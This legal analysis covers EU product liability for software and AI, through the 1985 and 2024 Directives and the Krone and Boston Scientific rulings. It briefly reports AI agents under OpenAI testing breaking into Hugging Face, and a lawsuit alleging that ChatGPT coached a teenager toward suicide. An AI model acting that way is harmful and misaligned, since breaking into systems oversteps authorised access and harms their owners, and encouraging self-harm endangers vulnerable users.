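# The Court of Justice rulings behind EU product liability for AI: Krone, Sanofi Pasteur and Boston Scientific

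## EU product liability law and its reform for software and AI

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their belongings. For four decades, its core in the European Union has been the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) (the 1985 Directive), a text of 22 articles. A directive requires member states to write certain rules into their own law. Someone burned by a faulty heater therefore sues under French, German or Austrian law, but that law must implement the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union decides what the directive means.

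Three of the Court's judgments on the 1985 Directive matter for artificial intelligence (AI), although none concerned AI. *Boston Scientific* (2015) dealt with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) with a vaccine, and *Krone* (2021) with a wrong health tip in a newspaper. The 1985 Directive's successor, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) (the 2024 Directive), expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive still governs earlier products.

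### The rules of 1985

Article 1 of the 1985 Directive makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer took every sensible precaution. In a negligence claim, which is a form of fault-based liability, the victim has to show that someone broke a duty of care, for example by skipping a test or ignoring a warning. The Directive's preamble justifies no-fault liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

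Although liability does not depend on fault, Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. That burden is easy enough to meet when a lawnmower's blade has flown off, but it can defeat a claim when only the maker understands how the product works. Much of the debate about AI liability is about this article.

Article 6 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, its reasonably expected use, and when it went into circulation. The test is based on what the public at large may expect, and it concerns safety rather than quality, so a translation program is not defective just because it produces clumsy prose. A product also does not become defective merely because a better one is released later.

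The producer can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 7. One defence is that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. Another, usually called the development-risk defence, is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Article 15 lets member states remove the development-risk defence, so its availability varies by country.

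Whether any of this applied to software depended on Article 2, which defines a product as "all movables" and includes electricity. In property law, movables are things other than land and buildings. A program built into a car raised little difficulty, since the victim could sue over the car. It is harder to call a program a movable thing when the customer downloads it, or uses it through a browser while it runs on the developer's servers. The mention of electricity could mean that the definition always covered intangible things, or that an intangible thing was covered only if specifically mentioned. In recital 3 of the 2024 Directive, one of the numbered explanations that open an EU law, the legislature acknowledged that new technologies, including AI, had produced legal uncertainty about the meaning of "product".

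### How the Court of Justice answers such questions

All three judgments are preliminary rulings under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. When a national judge finds that a case depends on the meaning of EU law, the judge pauses it and sends the Court of Justice one or more questions. National courts of final appeal must do this unless the Court has already settled the point or the answer is obvious. The parties, the Commission and the member states' governments may then submit their views.

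Where a case raises a new point of law, an Advocate General also gives an opinion. Advocates General are members of the Court, but they do not sit with the judges who decide the case. The judges often reach the same result as the Advocate General, sometimes for different reasons, so lawyers read the opinion alongside the judgment. The opinion is evidence of what the arguments were, but only the judgment is binding.

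The Court then interprets the EU rule and sends the case back to the national court, which decides the facts, such as whether a particular defibrillator was defective or a particular vaccine caused an illness. A preliminary ruling can therefore establish that EU law permits a certain kind of inference without establishing that the claimant should win.

The Court of Justice's answer binds the national court that asked. In practice it also binds other national courts, because EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law and the Court's interpretation establishes what the rule has meant since it came into force. A national court that doubts an earlier ruling can refer a new question to the Court, but cannot follow its own reading instead.

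### Two proposals and one law

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals. One, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, revised no-fault liability for defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive proposal, covered fault-based claims. It would have kept each country's negligence law but made AI cases easier to prove, through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and a presumption about causation. Someone injured by a household robot, for example, would sue its maker under the product rules. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's screening software has no injury of the kind those rules cover, and would have to show that somebody was at fault.

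Neither proposal went as far as Parliament had asked. In 2020, members called for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for anyone operating a high-risk AI system, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal.

The product proposal became the 2024 Directive, which Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, signed on 23 October 2024. It entered into force on 8 December that year, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Article 4 settles the earlier doubt about software by listing it as a product. Under Recital 13, this applies however the software is supplied, whether as a model in the cloud or a program on a device, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company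 that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

The kinds of damage that count have also grown, but they are still a closed list. Article 9 of the 1985 Directive and Article 6 of the 2024 Directive compare as follows (the ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro):

| Damage | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Death and personal injury | Yes | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
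| Property | Only items for private use, with a threshold of 500 ECU | Yes, except items used exclusively for professional purposes; no threshold |
| The defective product itself | No | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not mentioned | Yes, except data used for professional purposes |
| Pain and suffering | Left to national law | Yes, so far as national law allows it |
| Pure economic loss | No | No |

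Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury, property damage or corrupted data. Under the 2024 Directive, a violinist whose hand is injured by a defective AI system can recover lost concert fees, because they result from the injury, but not money lost on an investment that an AI adviser recommended. Under Recital 24, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either, though other laws may provide compensation. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so a company harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws.

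The other proposal was meant to cover fault-based claims, but it made little progress. Parliament suspended work on it until the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, was finished, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason in the annex to its work programme for the year, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose another type of approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October.

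The Commission's reason is weak as a report of failed negotiations. When the Commission made its announcement, Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the file in the European Parliament, had not yet published a draft report, and Parliament had tentatively scheduled its plenary vote for February 2026. The reason is more credible as a forecast, because Parliament's own internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked for its rejection. Euronews (2025) reported that at a hearing that April, Voss argued that a true digital single market needs liability rules, while the German liberal Svenja Hahn thought existing product liability and national tort law sufficient.

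Some critics saw American pressure instead. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris speech in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation of AI. It says the speech may have had an influence, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament did not take the matter to court, and its legal affairs committee rejected a challenge on 3 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Fault-based claims over AI therefore remain under national tort law, with no common EU rules (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

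### The attempt to revive AI liability rules

The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a plenary debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Van Sparrentak said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

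Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, replied that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he also pointed to the AI Act and the revised product liability rules, which already cover certain aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Greens and Socialists were out of touch with reality if they wanted extra rules at a time when Europe's AI companies were losing ground to rivals in the United States and China. She argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

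The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, the developer of an AI system is in much the same position as the maker of a charger. If the product is defective and injures someone, the developer must pay compensation without proof of fault. But existing law still leaves gaps. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, pointed out that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in has no claim under the 2024 Directive, whatever the agents did, because it is a company.

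The dispute does not strictly follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that Voss, like Benifei and van Sparrentak, was among the members pointing to gaps in the law. There are also alternatives to reviving the old text. A study Parliament published in July 2025 judged both the 2024 Directive and the withdrawn proposal insufficient for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

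### Which law covers which product

Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not on when the injury occurred. Article 21 of the 2024 Directive repeals the 1985 Directive from 9 December 2026, but the old rules still apply to products placed on the market or put into service before that date. As first published, Article 2 applied the new law to products placed on the market "after" 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May 2026, corrected this by changing the date in Article 2 to 8 December.

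It is harder to tell which directive applies to an AI model than to a toaster, because the model changes while it is on sale. If a company launched a chatbot in the EU in March 2026 and left it unchanged, an injury in 2027 would fall under the 1985 Directive, which leaves it uncertain whether the chatbot is a product. Under recital 40 of the 2024 Directive, a substantial modification through a software update or continuous learning counts as making the product available anew at the moment of the change. On that reading, if the company rebuilt the model in February 2027, the rebuilt chatbot would come under the new law.

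Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk. A patch for a display error would not qualify, but an update that lets a chatbot operate the user's heating system might, if the manufacturer had never assessed that use.

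High-risk AI systems that keep learning after release are a harder case. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand. A developer who foresees the learning may therefore keep an old system under the old product liability law, at least where the AI Act's test applies.

Some doubt remains because recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and Article 4 defines placing on the market as the *first* supply of a product in the EU, which fits badly with a second launch of the same model. The best support in the articles themselves is Article 17, which starts a new ten-year limit for claims when a substantially modified product becomes available. The definitions also leave it unclear whether a customer who subscribes to an unchanged model in 2027 receives a new product or the one the company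 launched in 2026.

Article 22 of the 2024 Directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring the necessary legislation into force. The deadline matters to victims because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows. Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's, with a few exceptions. The main exception is the development-risk defence, which Article 18 lets them restrict or exclude.

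### Why the old rulings still count

Under Article 11 of the 1985 Directive, a victim's rights end ten years after the producer put the actual product into circulation. Victims can therefore bring new claims over the last products the Directive governs until December 2036, and the three judgments apply directly to all these claims.

The rulings also bear on the 2024 Directive, because it keeps much of the earlier wording. A product is still defective when it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", though Article 7 adds the safety that Union or national law requires. Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the article also sets out presumptions in the claimant's favour. Where the legislature kept a phrase that the Court had already interpreted, it presumably kept the meaning too.

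It is harder to show that a particular judgment shaped a particular provision. According to recital 4 of the 2024 Directive, the reform aimed partly to reflect recent Court of Justice case law, but the Directive does not name any judgment. Evidence of a link has to come from the preparatory documents or, failing those, from a comparison of the wording. Recital 30, for example, allows a court to find a product defective without establishing its actual defectiveness if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which closely resembles the ruling in *Boston Scientific*. Recital 13 excludes information from the meaning of "product", and the obvious comparison is with *Krone*.

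## Krone: why harmful advice does not make a newspaper a defective product

On 31 December 2016 a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* carried a remedy for rheumatic pain that involved rubbing oil or lard into the sore area, pressing on a layer of freshly grated horseradish and leaving it there for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The remedy appeared in a daily column by a member of a religious order who was an expert in herbal medicine. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain.

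The reader sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag, and lost in two Austrian courts. She appealed again, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a printed newspaper can be a defective product because it contains a wrong health tip. *Produkthaftung für inhaltlich fehlerhafte Druckwerke* (Braun, Hajszan and Diensthuber, 2021) reports that most Austrian legal scholars thought product liability did not extend to the contents of printed works, while most German scholars thought it did. The main argument for including the contents was that people buy a newspaper for what is in it, not for the paper.

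### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Gerard Hogan advised the Court to answer no. Legh (2021) explains in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* that Hogan read the 1985 Directive as a law about physical things and their physical defects. A newspaper could be defective if a protruding staple or toxic ink injured a reader. In Krone, the paper and ink were harmless, and the fault was in the intellectual content.

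Hogan also worried that the opposite answer would make newspapers liable for harmful advice however careful they had been, which could threaten the freedom of the press. The same reasoning might extend to bad advice from lawyers and accountants. If the legislature had wanted such liability, Hogan wrote, it would have used "pellucidly clear and unmistakeable terms".

Part of Hogan's opinion bears on software. He was not persuaded by some scholars' suggestion that the Directive could cover defects in intangible content. He also thought that the blurred line between products and services should not matter for the Directive's application, according to *What's the worst that could happen?* (2021), a commentary on the opinion. That view gives little help to a judge who has to classify something that is partly a product and partly a service, as much software now is.

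### The judgment, step by step

The Court gave the same answer on 10 June 2021. In paragraphs 26 to 31, it restated that no-fault liability applies to movables, not services. This did not settle the case, because a newspaper is a movable, so the Court asked in paragraph 32 whether a service could become part of a physical item and make that item defective.

In paragraphs 33 to 36, the Court based its answer on what a defect is. Citing *Boston Scientific*, it looked for characteristics inherent in the product itself, including its presentation, its use and the time when it went into circulation. The advice was about horseradish and did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, so the newspaper was only the medium for a service.

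In paragraphs 37 to 41, the Court also argued from the structure of the law. The 1985 Directive contains no rule on damage from a service that a product merely carries, and the Court took this omission to be deliberate. Service providers and manufacturers fall under separate liability regimes, and the Court thought that separate legislation should govern services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), refers to a 1990 Commission proposal on the liability of service suppliers, which never became law. The Court reasoned that the opposite ruling would have eroded the distinction between products and services and exposed publishers to strict liability with no means of avoiding it.

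In paragraph 42, the Court held narrowly that inaccurate health advice about the use of a plant does not make a copy of a printed newspaper a "defective product", even if a reader follows the advice and is hurt. The Directive's no-fault liability therefore does not apply to the publisher, the printer or the author. The Court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects, so the reader could still try to show, under Austrian law, that someone had been careless.

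### The hospital cases and the critics

*Dutrueux* (2011) was one of two earlier judgments that helped the Court distinguish services from products. In that case, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a boy during surgery. The hospital had obtained the mattress from a supplier, so the hospital was a service provider, not a producer, and the Directive did not cover its liability.

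*González Sánchez* (2002) concerned a patient who caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, reads it as a ruling that the transfusion was a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) instead cites it for the point that the Directive allows claims based on fault or contract. The second reading fits *Krone* better, because the Court was making the same point there about the reader's other possible claims.

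In *Krone*, the Court did not mention its earlier ruling in *Veedfald* (2001). In that case, one hospital made a defective fluid for preparing a donor kidney, and another hospital under the same local authority used it. The Court held that the fluid was in circulation, as the Directive requires, even though nobody had marketed it. A service provider can therefore be liable as a producer if it made the defective item itself. This matters for technology companies because they often build the software behind their own services.

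Some lawyers accept the result in *Krone* but not all of the reasoning. In *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022), Piotr Machnikowski, a professor of civil law at the University of Wrocław, calls the Court's answer correct but finds some of its arguments unconvincing. Braun and colleagues object to specific points in Hogan's opinion. They do not see why *Dutrueux* is relevant, because the hospital in that case only used someone else's mattress, whereas Krone-Verlag produced the newspaper. They also question whether a printed column is a service in the ordinary sense. A lawyer advises a particular client on a particular problem, but a newspaper prints the same text for everyone, which makes it look more like an industrial product.

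The objection to *Dutrueux* is good, and it also affects the judgment because the Court cited that case. But the Court had a better argument, that the advice was about the horseradish, not the newspaper, and this argument does not depend on hospitals.

*What's the worst that could happen?* notes that instructions and warnings are part of any assessment of a product's safety, which raises the question of why faulty instructions count if faulty advice in a newspaper does not. On the Court's reasoning, instructions count when they concern the product they come with. If a jar of grated horseradish carried the same tip on its label, the tip would be part of the product's presentation, and the horseradish could be defective.

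Mantrov extends the ruling, concluding that neither the maker of a home heater nor the developer of its program is liable under the 1985 Directive if a fault in the program starts a fire. This conclusion is hard to draw from *Krone*, because the program determines how the heater itself behaves, which is clearly one of the heater's inherent characteristics.

### Information in the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive counts software as a product but keeps a rule close to the one in *Krone*. Recital 13 excludes information, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books, or to the mere source code of software. Dangerous recipes therefore do not make an e-book a defective product, just as they do not make a printed book one.

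Data does count in two situations. One is a digital manufacturing file, which contains the functional information needed to produce a physical object, for example on a 3D printer. Recital 16 treats these files as products, though it does not treat digital files as such as products. If a file for a bicycle part specifies walls that are too thin and the part snaps, the rider can bring a claim over the file.

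The other situation is a related service, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of traffic data continuously supplied to a navigation system. The 2024 Directive treats such a service as a component if it is under the control of the product's manufacturer. News of a closed bridge could therefore count as part of a product when supplied to a satnav, even though it could be excluded as information when printed in a travel guide.

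The distinction in recital 13 is older than *Krone*, though the judgment may have reinforced it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) traces the analysis of the old law's digital shortcomings to the Commission's White Paper on AI and the report published with it, both from 2020. A 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller had already proposed that liability should cover risks from what software does, but not from content it displays, such as recommendations in a video or an e-book.

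### Is a chatbot's answer information?

Recital 13 treats AI systems as products and excludes information, but a chatbot is an AI system whose output looks like information.

A developer can argue that a harmful answer is information and that the chatbot is only its medium, as the newspaper was in Krone. An injured user can reply that the newspaper only carried the horseradish tip, whereas the chatbot's software generated the answer, so the defect is in how the software works. Recital 13 gives this reply some support, because its examples, media files and e-books, are finished before anyone opens them, while a chatbot's answer is generated only when the user asks for it.

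The user seems to have the better argument. If everything an AI system wrote counted as excluded information, a model that only produces text could hardly ever be defective, which would be odd under a law that expressly includes AI systems. The developer can answer that including them would still matter for AI that drives cars or controls machinery. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and it has not yet had a case on it.

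The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that works on the development of European law, examined the problem in a June 2026 paper whose main authors include Machnikowski. The paper starts with litigation in the United States, where thousands of claimants have sued social media and chatbot providers. In one case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. The Institute expects similar claims in Europe and describes three ways the 2024 Directive might cover them.

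The simplest route is to treat the chatbot itself as a product. The difficulty is that the 2024 Directive covers software as a service, such as a program that a customer uses online, but not services as such. The European Law Institute tentatively proposes to ask who primarily uses the software. Someone who buys a car uses it, but someone who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses a car. For software, the Institute suggests four criteria:

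- who chooses this software for the task instead of some alternative;
- who decides when and how often to run it;
- who enters the prompts or other data;
- who is the first to check the output.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a good restaurant nearby is its user, but someone who consults a restaurant guide that runs a chatbot in the background is not, because the guide chose the tool. If a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the system is the developer's product, but the hospital provides its patients with a service. On this test, a companion chatbot, which people use for company and advice, is clearly a product.

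The car comparison is imperfect because a car dealer does not keep control of the engine after the sale, while a chatbot's developer runs the model on its own servers and can replace it overnight. The Institute acknowledges that such software makes it harder to separate supplying a product from using it. Still, by most of the four criteria, the person typing the prompts is comparable to the driver.

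The second route applies when a company provides a service using software it built itself. Suppose a social media company's own moderation system fills a person's feed with negative posts, and the person becomes depressed and attempts suicide. The feed may be a service, but under *Veedfald* the company might be liable as the manufacturer of the moderation software. The Institute is unsure whether the Court would extend *Veedfald* to software so closely tied to a service.

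The third route relies on the app through which people reach the service. The app is a product, and the service might count as a related service and therefore as a component of the app. The Institute itself wonders whether this is too far-fetched. The argument does seem backwards, because the app exists to give access to the service. It would also bring in much of what the Directive is supposed to leave out.

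### Displaying, selecting and generating

The Institute reads *Krone* as covering information that a system merely displays. It illustrates the limits with a social media user who looks for skin treatments and finds a horseradish recipe that gives eight hours instead of eight minutes. If another person made the typo and the platform shows the post unchanged, the post should be treated like a printed book. If the platform's AI wrote the recipe from various sources, its provider is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system.

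In an intermediate case, the platform holds many correct versions of the recipe, but its AI shows only the wrong one because it has learned to favour the longest treatment time. The AI wrote nothing, but its selection caused the injury, and the Institute would not apply the exemption for displayed content. This is the most contestable of its examples, because an editor also selects what to print, and Mantrov points out that *Krone* protected the publisher whether or not it had editorial control over the column. The difference must be that software made the selection, and software is now a product.

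Even if a chatbot is a product, its maker is liable under product liability law only if the chatbot is defective. To decide that, national courts will have to determine how much safety people may expect from it.

### Harm that passes through a human decision

The horseradish tip in *Krone* could injure a reader only if the reader followed it. Hogan counted this against the claim, because the newspaper had only influenced a decision and, in his view, the Directive required a direct link between a product and the damage. If courts took the same view of AI, the makers of most chatbots would face little risk of product liability, because a chatbot that only writes text can usually cause damage only if a person acts on what it writes.

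Braun and colleagues answer with the example of monitoring equipment that fails, so the guards see nothing wrong and take no precautions, and someone gets hurt. The equipment causes harm only by misleading the guards, yet Austrian courts accept liability for an ineffective product if people were entitled to rely on it for their safety. It would be strange to treat a medical AI system that misses a tumour more leniently than the failed monitoring equipment.

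The 2020 study took a similar view of software, and proposed that other people's foreseeable reactions should count as part of the software's operation. These reactions would include automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The 2024 Directive contains no such rule. According to the European Law Institute, it leaves national law to decide whether a person's own act breaks the causal link. Causation is especially hard to decide when a chatbot encourages a suicide, because other causes, such as bullying, may have contributed. The Directive's presumptions can help a claimant prove causation, but the result may still differ between countries.

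### The same advice in four forms

Imagine that the horseradish tip appears again, after the 2024 Directive has begun to apply, and that a reader suffers the same injury.

For a printed newspaper, the result is the same as in 2021. The tip is information and the newspaper is its medium, so the reader has to rely on other grounds of liability, such as fault.

The result is the same for an e-book, because recital 13 excludes its content from product liability. The result could change if the author had correctly written "minutes" but a bug in the reading app displayed "hours". The mistake would then come from the software, and the reader could bring a claim against the app's developer.

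The result is uncertain for a general chatbot. Suppose the user asks how long to leave the horseradish on, and the chatbot answers "two to five hours". Under the Institute's approach, the chatbot is a product and its answer is not exempt, because the software generated it. The user must still prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the burn. The developer would point out that the user chose to follow the answer, and perhaps that the chatbot displayed a warning. Under recital 31, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. If the chatbot had quoted the old newspaper column word for word, the developer could say that the chatbot had merely displayed someone else's information, and the case would be much closer to *Krone*.

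The claim is strongest against the maker of an app that reads a skin sensor and sets the treatment time. The app calculates the three hours from a measurement, and the European Law Institute treats a comparable app, which checks photographs of the skin for cancer, as a product. It should not matter if the calculation runs on the developer's server, since the app needs the result to set a time and the server's work would probably count as a related service. The user still decides to leave the horseradish on, but she relies on a measurement of her own skin, which gives her much more reason to trust the app than she would have to trust a newspaper column.

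## Boston Scientific: when a device is defective without proof of its own fault

Even the user of the skin-sensor app has to prove that the app was defective, which is hard if it works well for nearly everyone else. The problem was harder in *Boston Scientific*. Doctors had removed heart devices from three patients after the manufacturer warned that devices of the same types could fail, and no court had established that any of the three devices was faulty.

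### The warnings of 2005

The devices were Guidant pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, sold in Germany by a company that later merged with Boston Scientific Medizintechnik. In July 2005 Guidant told doctors that a part that sealed some of its pacemakers might gradually decay. The battery could then run down early, and the pacemaker could stop stimulating the heart without warning. Guidant advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers of patients who depended on them, and offered free replacements. Two patients insured with AOK Sachsen-Anhalt, a public health insurer, received new pacemakers that autumn. No expert examined the old ones, which no longer exist.

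The defibrillators, which give the heart a shock when its rhythm becomes life-threatening, had a magnetic switch that could stick closed. If it stuck while the magnet function was on, the device would fail to detect the dangerous rhythm and give no shock. Guidant advised doctors to turn the magnet function off. A patient insured with another fund, Betriebskrankenkasse RWE, still had surgery in March 2006 to replace a defibrillator that was eleven months old.

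The patients' claims had passed to their insurers, which sued for the costs. AOK sought €2,655.38 for one patient and €5,914.07 for the other. RWE sought about €20,400, of which an appeal court in Düsseldorf awarded €5,952.80. Article 5 of the 2024 Directive still allows insurers to sue on claims that have passed to them.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), the final judgment of Germany's highest civil court, gives the pacemaker figures. Of 78,000 pacemakers sold, about 28,000 were still in patients. Guidant predicted that 0.17% to 0.51% of these, or roughly 48 to 143 devices, would fail during their remaining life, and later raised the estimate to 0.31% to 0.88%. An expert put the probability of failure at 17 to 20 times the usual rate for pacemakers.

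The risk from the defibrillators looks much smaller. According to the companion judgment, also entitled *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), Guidant had confirmed four malfunctions in 46,000 devices (0.0087%) and suspected a fifth. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the pacemakers, however, because they count past malfunctions, while the pacemaker figures were forecasts of future failures.

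### A defect in the group

The Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice whether a pacemaker is defective if its product group has a noticeably increased risk of failure, and whether a defibrillator is defective if a significant number in its series have malfunctioned. The German court itself thought patients may expect a failure rate close to zero, because a faulty device can kill them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) on 5 March 2015. It held that the safety a person is entitled to expect depends on what a product is for and who uses it, so patients who rely on a heart device may expect a particularly high level of safety (paragraphs 38 and 39). It said the devices' lack of safety lay in their "abnormal potential for damage" (paragraph 40). If a group or production series of such products has a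 potential defect, a court may therefore classify every unit as defective without proof that the particular unit has the fault. The Court added that this shares the risks of modern production fairly between the victim and the producer.

The claimant still has the burden of proof, but can meet it with evidence about the group. This makes sense for the pacemakers, because Guidant had no test that could predict which would fail. An expert who examined a removed pacemaker might have found the seal intact, but could not have said whether it would have lasted another year. Doctors and patients therefore had to base decisions about surgery on the group's figures.

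### When surgery counts as damage

The 1985 Directive covers damage "caused by death or by personal injuries". None of the three patients had suffered a heart attack or a missed shock, so the damage was the operation to replace the device. The Court read the phrase broadly and held that the producer must pay for replacement surgery if it is necessary to overcome the defect. It also reasoned, more broadly, that compensation covers everything needed to remove the harmful consequences and restore the expected level of safety.

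The Court found that the cost of replacing the pacemakers was recoverable, since Guidant itself had told doctors to consider replacing them. For the defibrillators, Guidant had only advised turning off a function. If that was enough to make the device safe, the replacement operation was unnecessary and its cost was not recoverable. The Court left this question to the German judges and told them to take the patients' vulnerability into account.

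The Bundesgerichtshof decided both cases on 9 June 2015. AOK won. Boston Scientific argued that the pacemakers were less risky than comparable products, but raised this too late for the court to consider. Its development-risk defence also failed. The expert had called the fault unforeseeable, but also said that the seals in the affected batches fell short of 1999 standards and that better ones could have been made at the time.

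In the defibrillator case, the Bundesgerichtshof held that the device was defective but set aside the award to RWE. It sent the case back to the Düsseldorf court, which had not established whether turning off the magnet function would have been enough. The Düsseldorf court had also left open whether the device was actually faulty, because it thought the risk in the series sufficient. But the hospital had recorded that the patient's switch was broken and that staff could not read data from the device, which may have helped RWE. If doctors could not read the device, they may also have been unable to reprogram it, in which case Guidant's advice would have been of little use.

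### How much risk is too much?

The German court had asked about a "noticeably increased" risk and a "significant number" of malfunctions. The Court of Justice referred instead to a "potential defect" and set no threshold. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, criticises the Court for avoiding the difficult issues in the questions. Every product made in large numbers fails occasionally, and if one malfunction in 11,500 can make a whole series defective, it is not obvious why one in a million could not.

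An English High Court judgment of 2016, published by The National Archives, states as a general principle for medical devices that the greater the potential damage, the smaller the acceptable chance of it. One failure in 11,500 may be too many for a defibrillator but acceptable for a kettle that switches itself off too early. Neither this principle nor the German judgments give manufacturers a figure to aim for. The official summaries of the German judgments also differ. The one on pacemakers requires a noticeably increased risk of failure, while the one on defibrillators requires only that devices in the series have malfunctioned.

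A defect in law is a lack of safety, so a pacemaker that may stop without warning can be defective even while it still works, because it is less safe than its user is entitled to expect. This answers the objection that a risk of failure is not yet a defect, though the objection does show why a limit is needed. German courts have not treated every risk of failure in an implant as a defect. In a case about a hip prosthesis whose ceramic inlay broke, the lower courts dismissed the claim because the patient had not proved that a defect caused the fracture, according to the Bundesgerichtshof (2023). *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff* (Voigt, 2024) places the Bundesgerichtshof's ruling, which also went against liability for the maker, in a line of cases that began with the heart devices.

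It is also unclear which products the rule covers. The law firm Michelmores thought English courts might be open to applying it beyond implants. The Court's ruling refers to products "such as" pacemakers and defibrillators, which allows for others, but its reasoning depends on the users' vulnerability and the products' abnormal potential for harm. The rule might therefore cover a series of cars whose brakes sometimes fail, but it would not cover a series of phones that sometimes freeze.

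Some critics worry more about incentives. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, expects manufacturers to pass their higher costs on to patients, and thinks the Court neglected doctors' judgment. He argues that a doctor may be liable if a court finds that a replacement they performed was unnecessary, so doctors will hesitate to depart from the manufacturer's advice. This argument goes too far, because a doctor can make a reasonable decision on the information available even if a court later concludes that a simpler remedy would have worked. The Court also did not make the manufacturer's advice decisive, since the defibrillator case would then not have needed to go back to Germany.

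Bergkamp raises a different problem, that producers have no reason to monitor their products beyond the legal minimum unless what they learn reduces their liability. Guidant's own letters were indeed the main evidence against the company. But keeping quiet is a poor strategy for a device maker, because medical device rules require it to report the reasons for a systematic recall, and patients who are not warned may suffer much more expensive injuries.

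### Is recital 30 narrower?

Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024) gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products with particularly high safety expectations. Under the same recital, a product needs no individual proof of defect if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The Court had required only a "potential defect" in a "group" or series.

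Recital 30 is worded more narrowly, partly because it requires a proven defect in another product from the series. Suppose laboratory tests show that a pacemaker's seal will decay after ten years, but the oldest one in use is only six years old. The series has a potential defect, but nobody has yet proved that any one pacemaker is defective. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a court could find that a pacemaker with such a seal already lacks the safety its user is entitled to expect. That would be the proven defect, and recital 30 would cover the rest of the series. The recital also does not require an earlier judgment about another unit, since otherwise the first claimant could never benefit from it.

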